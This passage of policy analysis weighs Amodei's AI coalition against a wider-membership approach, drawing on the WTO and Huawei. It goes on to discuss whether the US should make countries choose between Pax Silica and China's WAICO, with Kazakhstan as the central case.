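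Amodei's best reply would be that his coalition is a way to reach wide membership, not a substitute for it. A few governments can agree on tests in months, while nearly 200 might take decades. World trade rules also began with a small group. Twenty-three countries signed the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade in 1947, and its successor, the World Trade Organization, now has more than 160 members. China negotiated for 15 years to join and changed thousands of laws and regulations to qualify.

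The same example shows the limits of the reply. China changed its laws but not its political system, and other members have complained about its trade practices ever since. The European Union had a similar experience with Hungary, which met the democratic conditions for joining in 2004 and later weakened its courts and press. Amodei's plan has no procedure for expelling members, which is a serious gap because a club has the most influence over a country just before letting it in.

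Ryan's point about verification is the hardest to answer. A coalition could grow to a hundred members and still be unable to see inside a Chinese data centre, and denying China chips gives Beijing little reason to allow it. His point about legitimacy seems easier to meet, since the coalition could give new members a vote on its standards. Wide membership doesn't guarantee results either. Nearly every country belongs to the Biological Weapons Convention, which still has no inspectors. The two plans could also run side by side, as NATO and the Non-Proliferation Treaty did, provided the coalition doesn't treat talks with outsiders as disloyalty.

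### Whether to force a choice

Pax Silica hasn't tested Amodei's theory of growth, because it doesn't require less democratic members to change anything. The draft letter introduces a different condition, loyalty. Supporters can reasonably say that a coalition means little if its members also help build the competing one, and that a member of both might pass on plans or technology. *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, already calls the inner group an "exclusive small circle", so US officials may feel they have little goodwill to lose in Beijing.

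Forcing others to choose between the United States and China has worked before when the United States offered something China couldn't match, as when G42 broke with Huawei. Britain decided to remove Huawei from its 5G networks in July 2020, two months after American sanctions threatened the company's chip supply. Britain could buy from Ericsson and Nokia instead. Many poorer countries kept Huawei because it was cheaper and the United States offered them nothing comparable.

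By this measure Washington has leverage over Kazakhstan, which needs Nvidia's chips. But only one country is in both groups, so the letter could immediately cause at most one departure from WAICO. The larger effect would be on countries that haven't joined Pax Silica. WAICO's founders include Indonesia, the world's largest nickel producer; Brazil, which has some of the largest rare-earth reserves; and South Africa, which dominates platinum mining. Freedom House rates Brazil and South Africa Free. A ban on dual membership would make each of the three harder to recruit, which would hurt the coalition whether it is based on supplies or on democracy.

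The Next Web's *The US is about to tell 35 countries to choose* reports that, within hours of the leak, the China analyst Rui Ma argued that other governments are watching one side restrict access while the other promotes open technology, and that alliances aren't permanent. She is probably right about how an ultimatum would look to a government already worried about depending on the United States. But her argument is too kind to Beijing, which has also used mineral exports as leverage.

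A narrower demand would give more protection with fewer drawbacks. Washington could require that no Chinese company use the chips at Ekibastuz and that no Huawei equipment connect to them, without objecting if Kazakh officials attend training courses in Shanghai. The Dutch and Japanese controls work this way. They restrict what companies may sell but leave both governments free to talk to China. Kazakhstan plans to open the first 186 megawatts of its new data centre capacity in 2027. If the United States licenses the chips while Kazakhstan is still in WAICO, other governments will conclude that they can safely join both WAICO and the coalition.
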